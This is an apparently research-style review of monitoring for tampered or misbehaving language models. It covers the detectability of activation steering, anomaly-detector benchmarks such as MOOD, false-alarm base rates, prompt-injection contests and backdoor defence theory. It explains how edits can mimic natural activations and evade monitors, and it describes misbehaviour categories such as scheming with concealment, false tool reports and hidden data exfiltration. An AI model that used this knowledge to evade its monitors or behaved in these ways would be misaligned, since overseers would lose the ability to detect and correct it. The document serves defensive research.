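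However, the researchers chose one task and layer per model for its strong steering effect, and another experiment in the same paper shows that a well-placed edit can be small. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They then edited the activation to change one part of the written state, without changing the visible text. The edit shifted the activation by the average difference between the two states, within 16 of its 3,584 dimensions. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for similar edits along random directions. On the second version, the false state persisted through the next three steps about 86% of the time.

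An edit like this imitates an activation that the model produces in other circumstances, so a distance detector would have little to detect. The network doesn't correct the edit either, because later layers process the false value as they would a real one. Comparison with a trusted copy could still reveal it.

### Natural and synthetic activations

If networks could distinguish activations only by their features, an artificial mixture of real features should have the same plateau as a natural activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested this with features from a sparse autoencoder. The simpler method replaced each active feature in a natural activation with another that was active about as often. A more careful method also preserved how closely each feature's direction matched that of the strongest feature.

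The researchers first moved natural activations towards different targets and recorded the step at which the last layer changed fastest. This took an average of 41.1 steps when the target was another natural activation and 52.5 when it was a random point. The carefully built synthetic activations came close to the natural ones at 43.5, while the simpler ones took 49.6. But when the researchers started from synthetic activations, the plateaus around them were weaker than those around natural activations. GPT-2 therefore responds to some structure that even the careful method did not reproduce.

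*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B treat natural and unnatural activations. It made "Gaussian" activations by sampling from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural ones, and "shuffled" activations by shuffling each coordinate's values independently across natural ones. The Gaussian activations are an especially useful comparison because they have the same average Mahalanobis distance as natural ones, so a detector that relies on that distance would have trouble telling the two apart.

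The first signal is norm growth, the length of an activation after a layer divided by its length before. Natural activations usually grow slightly at each layer, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. A threshold on this ratio separated the two well at some layers and hardly at all at others.

The second signal is what the researchers call a velocity barrier. They draw a circle through two activations of equal length, pass every point on it through several layers, and measure how fast the output changes along the circle. Two natural activations usually have a barrier between them, a stretch where a small turn changes the output a great deal. The activations lie on either side of it, in areas called basins, where the output changes slowly. Two synthetic activations usually share one basin, with no barrier between them.

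| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth, natural or Gaussian, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth, natural or Gaussian, worst layer | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
| Barrier height, natural or Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Barrier height, natural or shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The figures of 0.938 to 0.996 measure how well barrier height separates pairs of natural activations from pairs of synthetic ones, none of which came from steering. They do not measure how well a monitor could detect a single edited activation in live traffic.

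The study also found evidence that Llama corrects synthetic activations. When the researchers inserted one, its norm growth gradually approached the natural rate over the following layers. A monitor that relied on norm growth would therefore have to measure it soon after the insertion.

Steering could be harder to detect than synthetic noise, because effective steering seems to move an activation from one natural basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in separate basins. Moving only the first token of an answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and later tokens fell into the same basin without further edits. In another test, the researchers steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that it landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On text from a new source,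 this method produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The most effective edits may therefore be the ones that later layers process most like natural activations.

### Recovery in the visible answer

A large model sometimes recovers from steering partway through its written answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt. The researchers set the strength of each steering vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

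In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation that included a reference to an unrelated law of optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

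To find features that contribute to these restarts, the researchers compared questions paired with their own answers to questions paired with the wrong answers, and found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that differed. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of answers with more than one attempt by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery, which was 4.2% in that test. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features cut recovery by 30 to 45%. The features play some part in restarts, but most restarts still happened without them.

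Two further controls tested whether the model was responding to the steering or to its own off-topic text. In the first, the researchers copied the off-topic beginning of a steered answer into a new run without steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2 to 3% of matched runs with steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about half of those with steering. The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect anything unusual in its activations.

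The second control tested what happens after a restart, while the steering is still active. Without on-topic text to continue from, steered answers scored 8.7 for relevance. Continuing from an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction raised this to 30.4, but the model's actual text after the restart scored 54.5. On-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to steering, and the experiment can't separate the two.

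An alarm based on these restarts would miss more than 92% of steered answers, even at steering strengths chosen to produce restarts. Restarts would also be hard to interpret in models trained to reason step by step, which often correct themselves without any steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of answers with restarts to 31.7% and the share with successful recoveries to 14.8%. But the same instruction could interfere with steering that the provider had approved.

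### Looking for the response downstream

Plateaus become flatter with more layers between the edit and the reading, and synthetic activations gradually lose their unusual norm growth. A monitor that reads only a late layer may therefore miss a small edit that was obvious at the layer where it happened.

But other signals grow with depth. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to report steering. An injection at layer 28 initially weakened the signal for reporting it, but the signal recovered over the next six layers and exceeded its normal level by layer 34. To eliminate detection, the researchers had to hold the attention outputs at their normal values throughout layers 29 to 41. The best layer for a monitor therefore depends on whether it is meant to detect the edit itself or the network's response.

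An edit can also activate parts of the network that ordinary text leaves inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts "hidden pathways". A monitor could detect tampering by looking for computation that natural inputs don't cause, regardless of how far the edited activation is from normal.

Liu and Chen (2026) carried out the closest test of this idea in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, though their aim was to help researchers interpret experiments rather than to build a security monitor. They planted extra pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt but could respond when an edit pushed activations beyond their usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could determine exactly which edits had relied on them.

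Their detector runs the later layers a second time and limits each neuron to the range seen in natural runs that gave the same answer. The score is the part of the model's preference that disappears:

score = (preference in the edited run − preference with limits) / typical natural preference

Suppose an edited model prefers "she" to "he" by 4 logits. If the limits reduce that preference to 1 logit and the typical preference is 3 logits, the score is 1. If the edit had worked through ordinary computation, the limits would barely change the preference and the score would be near zero.

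Among edits that produced the intended answer, this score distinguished those that relied on a planted pathway from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, provided that the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. Distance from the nearest natural activations at the edited layer did much worse. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other edits were.

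The detector was much weaker when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, with AUROC falling to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neurons with those in similar natural runs raised AUROC to 0.73–0.85 in several settings, but it stayed near chance on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures measure how well the test separated edits that used an abnormal pathway from edits that did not. They are not detection rates for tampering, because every case was an edit. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range, so an alarm based on this signal would have missed nearly all of these edits. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes of one specially restricted kind of edit depended on such activity on a grammar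 task. The detector also needs a choice between two known answers, which an open-ended conversation doesn't provide.

Norm growth would be easier to test in a live service, because a monitor that already reads neighbouring layers only has to divide one activation's length by another's. But Finlayson and colleagues did not report how well it separates steered activations from unsteered ones, or how often it would raise false alarms on varied, harmless traffic. None of these studies tested whether the network's response to unnatural activations can serve as a tampering alarm.

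## Can an alarm tell danger from harmless novelty?

An activation can look abnormal because someone is attacking the model or because a user has asked for something harmless that the calibration set did not cover. A distance score treats both cases alike. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, published in May 2026, tests how much this matters. It introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that measures how well monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. The benchmark also includes harmless but unfamiliar conversations.

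### How MOOD keeps the failures unseen

Developers have trained existing safety classifiers on so many known failures that a tester can hardly find a new one. The MOOD researchers therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow collection of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour that they had kept out of it:

- jailbreaks, including requests written in a simple cipher
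- false reports about tools, such as claiming to have created a playlist after the tool returned an error
- hidden tool use, such as quietly emailing a user's data while answering a question about prime numbers
- insecure computer code
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning sets out a harmful goal and a plan to conceal it
- extreme flattery
- controlling advice that nudges the user into harmful actions

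A language model checked the training data for leaks. For each of the seven kinds, it found possible matches in at most 7.8% of the training conversations, and the researchers attribute most of these to the checking model's mistakes.

The main tests combined a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with two anomaly detectors. One computes the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's last-layer activation at the last token from those of safe training conversations. The other uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text, averaged over its tokens. Both detectors work from the conversation's text rather than the assistant's activations, so they would miss an edit to those activations that left the text looking normal.

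Distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the classifier's scores are much smaller, so the researchers added them with a weight:

combined score = classifier score + λ × anomaly score

If λ were 0.1, a conversation with a classifier score of −4 would get a combined score of 2 at a distance of 60 and 6 at a distance of 100. A very unusual conversation can therefore cross the threshold even when the classifier rates it safe. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar harms, and did not use the unseen failures to tune it. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations, about 22 out of 2,160, scored above it.

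| Share detected (Gemma 2 9B) | Classifier alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
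| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| *Average of all eight* | *38.8%* | *44.8%* | *45.7%* |
| *Average of the seven unseen kinds* | *31.3%* | *38.1%* | *39.2%* |

The published averages cover all eight rows, including the one for familiar harms. Without that row, the averages are six or seven percentage points lower, but the anomaly detectors add slightly more.

The gain also varied between models. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier and both detectors together averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a classifier about 20 times larger, which averaged 36.0% on its own. On the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

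### Why some misbehaviour looks normal

No method in the study detected even 20% of the insecure code or of either kind of tool deception. Perplexity is weak here because it is averaged over the whole conversation. Flattery makes many words in an answer surprising, but a false report about a tool may depend on one short sentence, which barely changes the average.

To understand the distance detector, the researchers plotted the leading directions of variation in the activations of their 32-billion-parameter Qwen classifier. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling advice fell along the same line, so distance added fairly little to what the classifier already detected. The researchers suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. Their classifier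 was trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations, which did not require it to represent how a new kind of unsafe conversation differed from the old ones.

The tool deception and insecure code lay well away from the line, and the study reports large relative gains for them, but the classifier alone had caught almost none of these cases. With distance added, the Qwen monitor still detected only 3.6% of false reports about tools, 0.4% of hidden tool use and 3.2% of insecure code. A conversation can look clearly separate in a plot and still not trigger the alarm, because its score must exceed those of 99% of ordinary conversations. This is especially likely if the classifier confidently rates the conversation safe.

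Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same merging in image classifiers. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of only 0.537. On larger networks, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, directions chosen to detect one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of other sets.

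In MOOD, Gemma's activations gave worse results before the safety training than after it, even though a language model learns far more distinctions from its original training than an image classifier with three categories does. Distance computed from the original model's last-token activations gave an average of 39.4%, barely above the classifier alone.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD measures false alarms on harmless novelty using 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their content remained harmless, and the alarm threshold stayed at the level that flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations.

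| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average detection rate | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With distance and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With a second model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The distance detector flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, so its 1% false positive rate applied only to the kind of traffic used to set the threshold. The classifier flagged none, but it may simply rate all Swahili as safe, and MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations to test this. The fifth row deserves more attention than the study gives it. The researchers asked a separate model, trained only to follow instructions, how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding that answer to the classifier's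 score produced a smaller gain in detection but very few false alarms on Swahili.

The Swahili result also casts doubt on a claim about Trust The Typical, the text-based detector that learns only from harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues trained it on English and report AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic prompts in 14 languages. They take this as evidence that harmful content departs from normal text in a similar way in every language. But the harmless prompts in these comparisons came from their own safe collection, not from ordinary conversation in each language, so a detector that flagged everything written in Japanese would have done well on the Japanese test.

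Classifiers trained on labelled misuse make a different kind of error from distance detectors, which have most trouble with harmless requests unlike anything in their calibration set. Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe has most trouble with harmless requests that resemble attacks. When they tried it on new material without changing its thresholds, the stricter setting flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2.0% of harmless questions about computer security. The looser setting flagged 5.7% of the security questions. Distance detectors can make this error too. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, one version of Trust The Typical had a false positive rate of 22% when set to catch 95% of harmful requests.

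### Updating the detector

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set of normal examples reduced the false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average detection rate unchanged at 44.8%. The MOOD paper concludes that developers can easily remove such false alarms once someone has confirmed that the inputs are harmless.

So few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by variance. Suppose that ordinary conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili ones lie 100 units away. Their squared distance along that direction is 10,000. If 20 of them join a calibration set of 40,000, they make up only 0.05% of it, but they raise the variance to about

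1 + 0.0005 × 100² = 6

The squared distance then falls to about 1,700. If a share p of the examples lies far out in one direction, the squared distance of a similar point cannot exceed about 1/p, however far out those examples are.

The same calculation shows that the update makes the detector less sensitive to everything that moves activations in that direction, including harmful requests in Swahili. The operator then depends mainly on the classifier to catch those requests, and nobody has tested whether this classifier can. MOOD also tested only one addition, while a real service would need examples of many languages, professions, file formats and new products. Each addition widens the region that counts as normal, and the study did not measure how sensitive the detector would remain after fifty of them.

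A reviewer also has to decide that the new examples are harmless. If the reviewer mistakenly approves 20 examples of a new attack, the variance grows in the direction that would have revealed it. In an extreme case of a bad baseline, Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred answers in a public collection of conversations as the safe set and the rejected answers as the harmful set, but the preferred answers contained lists of profanities and other toxic text. No method did much better than chance. The two sets were also very similar to begin with, which added to the difficulty, but the researchers conclude that their method depends on a carefully chosen safe set.

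An update can also do the opposite and treat unfamiliar prompts as attacks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *AdaptiveGuard*, with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant. A small GPT-2 classifier labels each prompt safe or unsafe. If a prompt's activation lies further from both the safe and unsafe groups than those of 99% of the training prompts, the system also marks the prompt as new and immediately fine-tunes the classifier on it.

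The researchers tested this on ten types of jailbreak. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts as new, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the same threshold had flagged only 1% of the training prompts. The classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on further examples of the same attack, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. When a single classifier learned all ten attacks in turn, it blocked every test prompt of each type once it had learned that type.

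This is good evidence that a detector can learn new attacks quickly, but the experiment left out the harder problem of false alarms. Every prompt used for the updates was a jailbreak that the detector had correctly identified. In live traffic, the system would also update on harmless prompts flagged by mistake, which would train the classifier to block them. One of the ten attacks translates a harmful request into Zulu. A classifier that learned to block every Zulu prompt would get a perfect score on that attack, and Yang and colleagues included no harmless Zulu prompts that could have exposed the mistake.

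MOOD adds flagged conversations to its harmless examples, and AdaptiveGuard adds them to its attack examples, so both need someone to judge which flagged conversations are harmless and which are attacks. How much work this takes depends on how many of the alarms are false.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose that a service receives ten million requests a day and 100 of them are bad. A monitor with a 45% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 45 of the bad requests and flags about 100,000 harmless ones. In general, if a share b of requests is bad, the detection rate is r and the false positive rate is f, then

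share of alarms that are true = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

Here b is 0.00001, and 0.045% of alarms are true, or about one in 2,200. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 3,300 hours a day, the work of over 400 people. An automatic update that treated every flagged prompt as an attack would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. At the 12 to 16% false positive rates of Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, the monitor would raise well over a million false alarms a day.

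Better detection would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all 100 bad requests would still raise 100,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true at a detection rate of 45%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 4.5 in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 670,000 harmless test requests with no false alarms, and MOOD's familiar safe set has 2,160.

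A stricter threshold also removes much of the benefit of the anomaly detectors. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding distance raised the MOOD classifier's average from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, it raised the average only from 33.7% to 34.9%.

A system can tolerate more false alarms if it sends the first monitor's alarms to a second check, as Cunningham and colleagues do. At the rates they measured on live Claude traffic, ten million requests would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. An earlier version of their system used a small language model as the first stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. It refused about the same share of requests as a single large classifier with less than a fifth of the computation, though other improvements contributed to the reduction.

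Another way is to watch a small group of requests more closely. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million would have the model do something hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending money, and 50 of the 100 bad requests are among them. The share of bad requests in this group is 0.5%, compared with 0.001% of all requests. The table compares these options, assuming the second check confirms 90% of true alarms and dismisses 99% of false ones.

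| Arrangement | Bad requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 1% false positives | 45 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
| The same, with a second check | 41 | 1,000 | 25 |
| All requests, 2% false positives, with a second check | 51 | 2,000 | 39 |
| High-stakes actions only, 1% false positives | 23 | 100 | 4 |
| High-stakes actions only, 2% false positives | 28 | 200 | 7 |

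Whether the extra false alarms in the last row are worthwhile depends on what each error costs. If p is the chance that a flagged request is bad, it makes sense to pause the request when

p × cost of missing it > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If wrongly deleting a database does 1,000 times as much harm as asking someone to confirm the deletion, pausing is worthwhile whenever p, the chance that an alarm is real, is above about 0.1%. Raising the false positive rate on high-stakes actions from 1% to 2% adds about six true alarms and 100 false ones, so each extra alarm has roughly a 5% chance of being real. The chance is 0.045% for an average alarm across all traffic, so even a brief pause would not be justified under the same assumption.

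The assumption about the second check is optimistic, because the check has to recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. The MOOD classifier caught none of the insecure code, so a second classifier trained on the same data would probably reject nearly every correct alarm about it. The second check needs information that the first monitor doesn't have. This could come from a more capable model, a person or a record of what the tools did. The second check also cannot recover the 55 bad requests that the first monitor missed.

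### Standard safeguard or wrong question

The MOOD paper argues that the extra false alarms from anomaly detection may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures that no training set covers. It recommends anomaly detection as a standard part of monitoring, alongside a safety classifier.

Training the classifier on a wider range of known failures is a strong alternative, according to the researchers' own data. When they trained the Gemma 2 9B classifier on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh, it detected an average of 51.8% across the seven tests, compared with 39.2% for the narrowly trained classifier combined with both anomaly detectors. Detection of hidden tool use rose from 2.8% to 40.7%. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. The benefit was also uneven, with detection of insecure code reaching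 only 1.9%. The researchers therefore advise against relying on varied training data alone.

Li and colleagues reject the approach more fundamentally. They argue that a distance score shows only whether an input produced unusual features, while the defender wants to know whether it came from a different source. They say no adjustment to the score can fix this. Their experiments used images, but the objection is at least as serious for a security alarm, which has to show that an input is dangerous as well as unfamiliar. Some detectors in the quirky-model tests had a similar problem, because they probably responded only to an unfamiliar kind of name.

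Ganguly and colleagues defend learning from safe examples alone, but they too recommend a mixed system, in which the anomaly detector screens for clear outliers and a model that can reason about a user's intent handles the cases near the boundary.

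## Do detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on attacks prepared in advance. A real attacker may read the paper describing a detector and revise the attack after each failed attempt. Three kinds of such attackers need separate treatment because they control different things. The first writes the input, as in a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and controls only the words. The second influenced the training and can design a backdoor to evade a particular detector. The third is the model itself, which might learn to keep its activations looking normal.

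### Scores on fixed attacks

A detection rate on a fixed set of attacks is an average over that set. An informed attacker needs only one attack that works, so robustness depends on the worst case:

score on a fixed test = average detection rate over the attacks in the test

robustness = lowest detection rate over all the attacks that somebody could find

A detector's average detection rate across kinds of attack can be much higher than its rate against an attacker who finds its weakness. Suppose a detector catches every attack of 99 kinds and none of the hundredth kind. It scores 99% on a test with equal numbers of each kind, but it catches none of the attacks from someone who finds the hundredth kind and keeps using it.

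An attacker who learns nothing between attempts can still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the operator closes an account at its third alarm, the chance that any attempt from that account gets through falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. This is one reason to combine a monitor with measures aimed at users. Kramár and colleagues suggest doing so for their Gemini probes, which did little to stop adaptive attacks.

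A detector can do well on a fixed test and still miss inputs designed to fool it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten proposed detectors of manipulated images and concluded that such images were much harder to detect than people had thought. Activation probes have the same weakness. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 on unfamiliar data missed 8% of the first cases written to fool it and 63.6% of those written later, after feedback.

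### Tramèr's theorem

A sceptic can sometimes show that a claim of robustness is implausible without finding a successful attack, by using a theorem that Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The theorem applies to classifiers, such as a network that sorts photographs, and to attackers who can change an input by at most a distance ε.

In this setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The theorem shows that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never has to reject anything and is robust at distance ε/2, with no more errors than the detector. The construction has two steps:

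1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within distance ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

This works because the original input x is at most ε/2 from the altered input x̂. The detector accepts x, and x is within range of the search, so the search always finds something. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector makes no mistakes within that distance, so the label is correct. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

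The search in the second step would take far too long for a neural network, so nobody could use this classifier in practice. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits how robust classifiers can be. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, the results are probably wrong.

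Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The results for the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, implied an accuracy of at least 81% where the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

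The theorem also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at distance ε. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this equivalence well. On the same photographs, the best guaranteed accuracy was 37% for a detector and 39% for a classifier at half the distance.

The theorem applies less well to language models. It assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, but a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt. It also assumes that each input has one correct label, but a request to a chatbot usually has many acceptable answers.

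Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, show that the theory changes when a task has many acceptable answers. For learnable classification tasks, they prove that there must be an attack that fools every much weaker defender without looking unusual, a defence that withstands every much weaker attacker, or both. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing power. Ignoring constants, a side with a million units would beat any opponent with fewer than a thousand.

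This result can fail for tasks with many valid answers when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task where neither the universal attack nor the fixed defence exists, but a defender can still win by doing extra computation after seeing the input. Although the task is artificial, it gives some theoretical support for sending suspicious requests to a slower second check instead of relying on a fixed probe alone.

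### Informed attackers who choose the words

The people who build defences have also tested them against informed attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to get hidden instructions past the defences of a simulated email assistant. The organisers explained how each defence worked, gave feedback on every attempt and did not penalise failure. One defence was TaskTracker, the activation probe from *Get my drift?* designed to detect a change of task. The organisers calibrated each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless inputs.

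The participants made 461,640 attempts. Text classifiers caught only 60 to 68% of the attacks. A language model acting as a judge caught 99.4%, and participants needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it as they did for the text classifiers. Combining several defences also made successful attacks much rarer. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences using what they had learned and ran the contest again, which is closer to how a company would respond to real attacks.

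The organisers later tried the collected attacks on other models. Fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the collected attacks succeeded. The participants had not designed their attacks for SecAlign, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Results on fixed prompt injections may not hold against an attacker who knows the detector. Min and colleagues caught every injected instruction written in ordinary language, but they did not test jailbreaks or injections written to evade their detector.

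### The defendability game

An attacker who shapes the training has more freedom, because training determines what the activations look like. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this attacker with a simple game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They focus on runtime detection because earlier work had proved that a defender who can inspect only the model cannot detect some backdoors.

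The game uses functions that output 0 or 1, all from a class that both players know, such as the decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
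4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, the input and as many random examples of the function's behaviour as the method needs, but not the result of the coin toss.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored pair wins, and so does any case in which the attacker broke the rule in step 3.

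The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it, because otherwise detection could be impossible. In the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f whose single 1 is at the trigger, then make f* by moving the 1 to another random place, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with its 1 at a random place and an unrelated random input, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

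### Defenders with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3. They can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot do this for any four points. The best confidence the defender can achieve is

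max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost always if the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in VC, and may do no better than guessing if it changes many more.

The attacker's side of the proof uses a set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it draws ordinary inputs only from that set. The attacker changes only the trigger's label. Some function in the class produces each labelling, so the backdoored function looks as ordinary as the original.

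The defender learns a new function from a random sample of the suspect function's outputs, then checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the rare inputs where the backdoor changed the output, so the new function predicts the original function's output. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote.

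For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 answers. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer, and learning from a clean sample gives an error rate of at most 0.5%. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow for large problems. But if a class has a polynomial-time learning algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, the defender can use that algorithm instead and take the same vote, and the defence then also runs in polynomial time.

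Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. Christiano and colleagues show that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and count the tests, without learning from examples. If a backdoored tree differs from the original on one input but matches it on nearly all others, at least one of the two trees must apply many tests to that input. An original tree of limited size rarely applies that many tests to a random input, so a high count suggests a backdoor.

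They call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer, as ARC had proposed for neural networks. They also describe a logical formula with a backdoor that never produces an unusual pattern at any single step, so a defender may have to rewrite a function before its mechanism becomes visible. Liu and Chen's detector had similar difficulty with pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

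No efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation on fixed-length inputs, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

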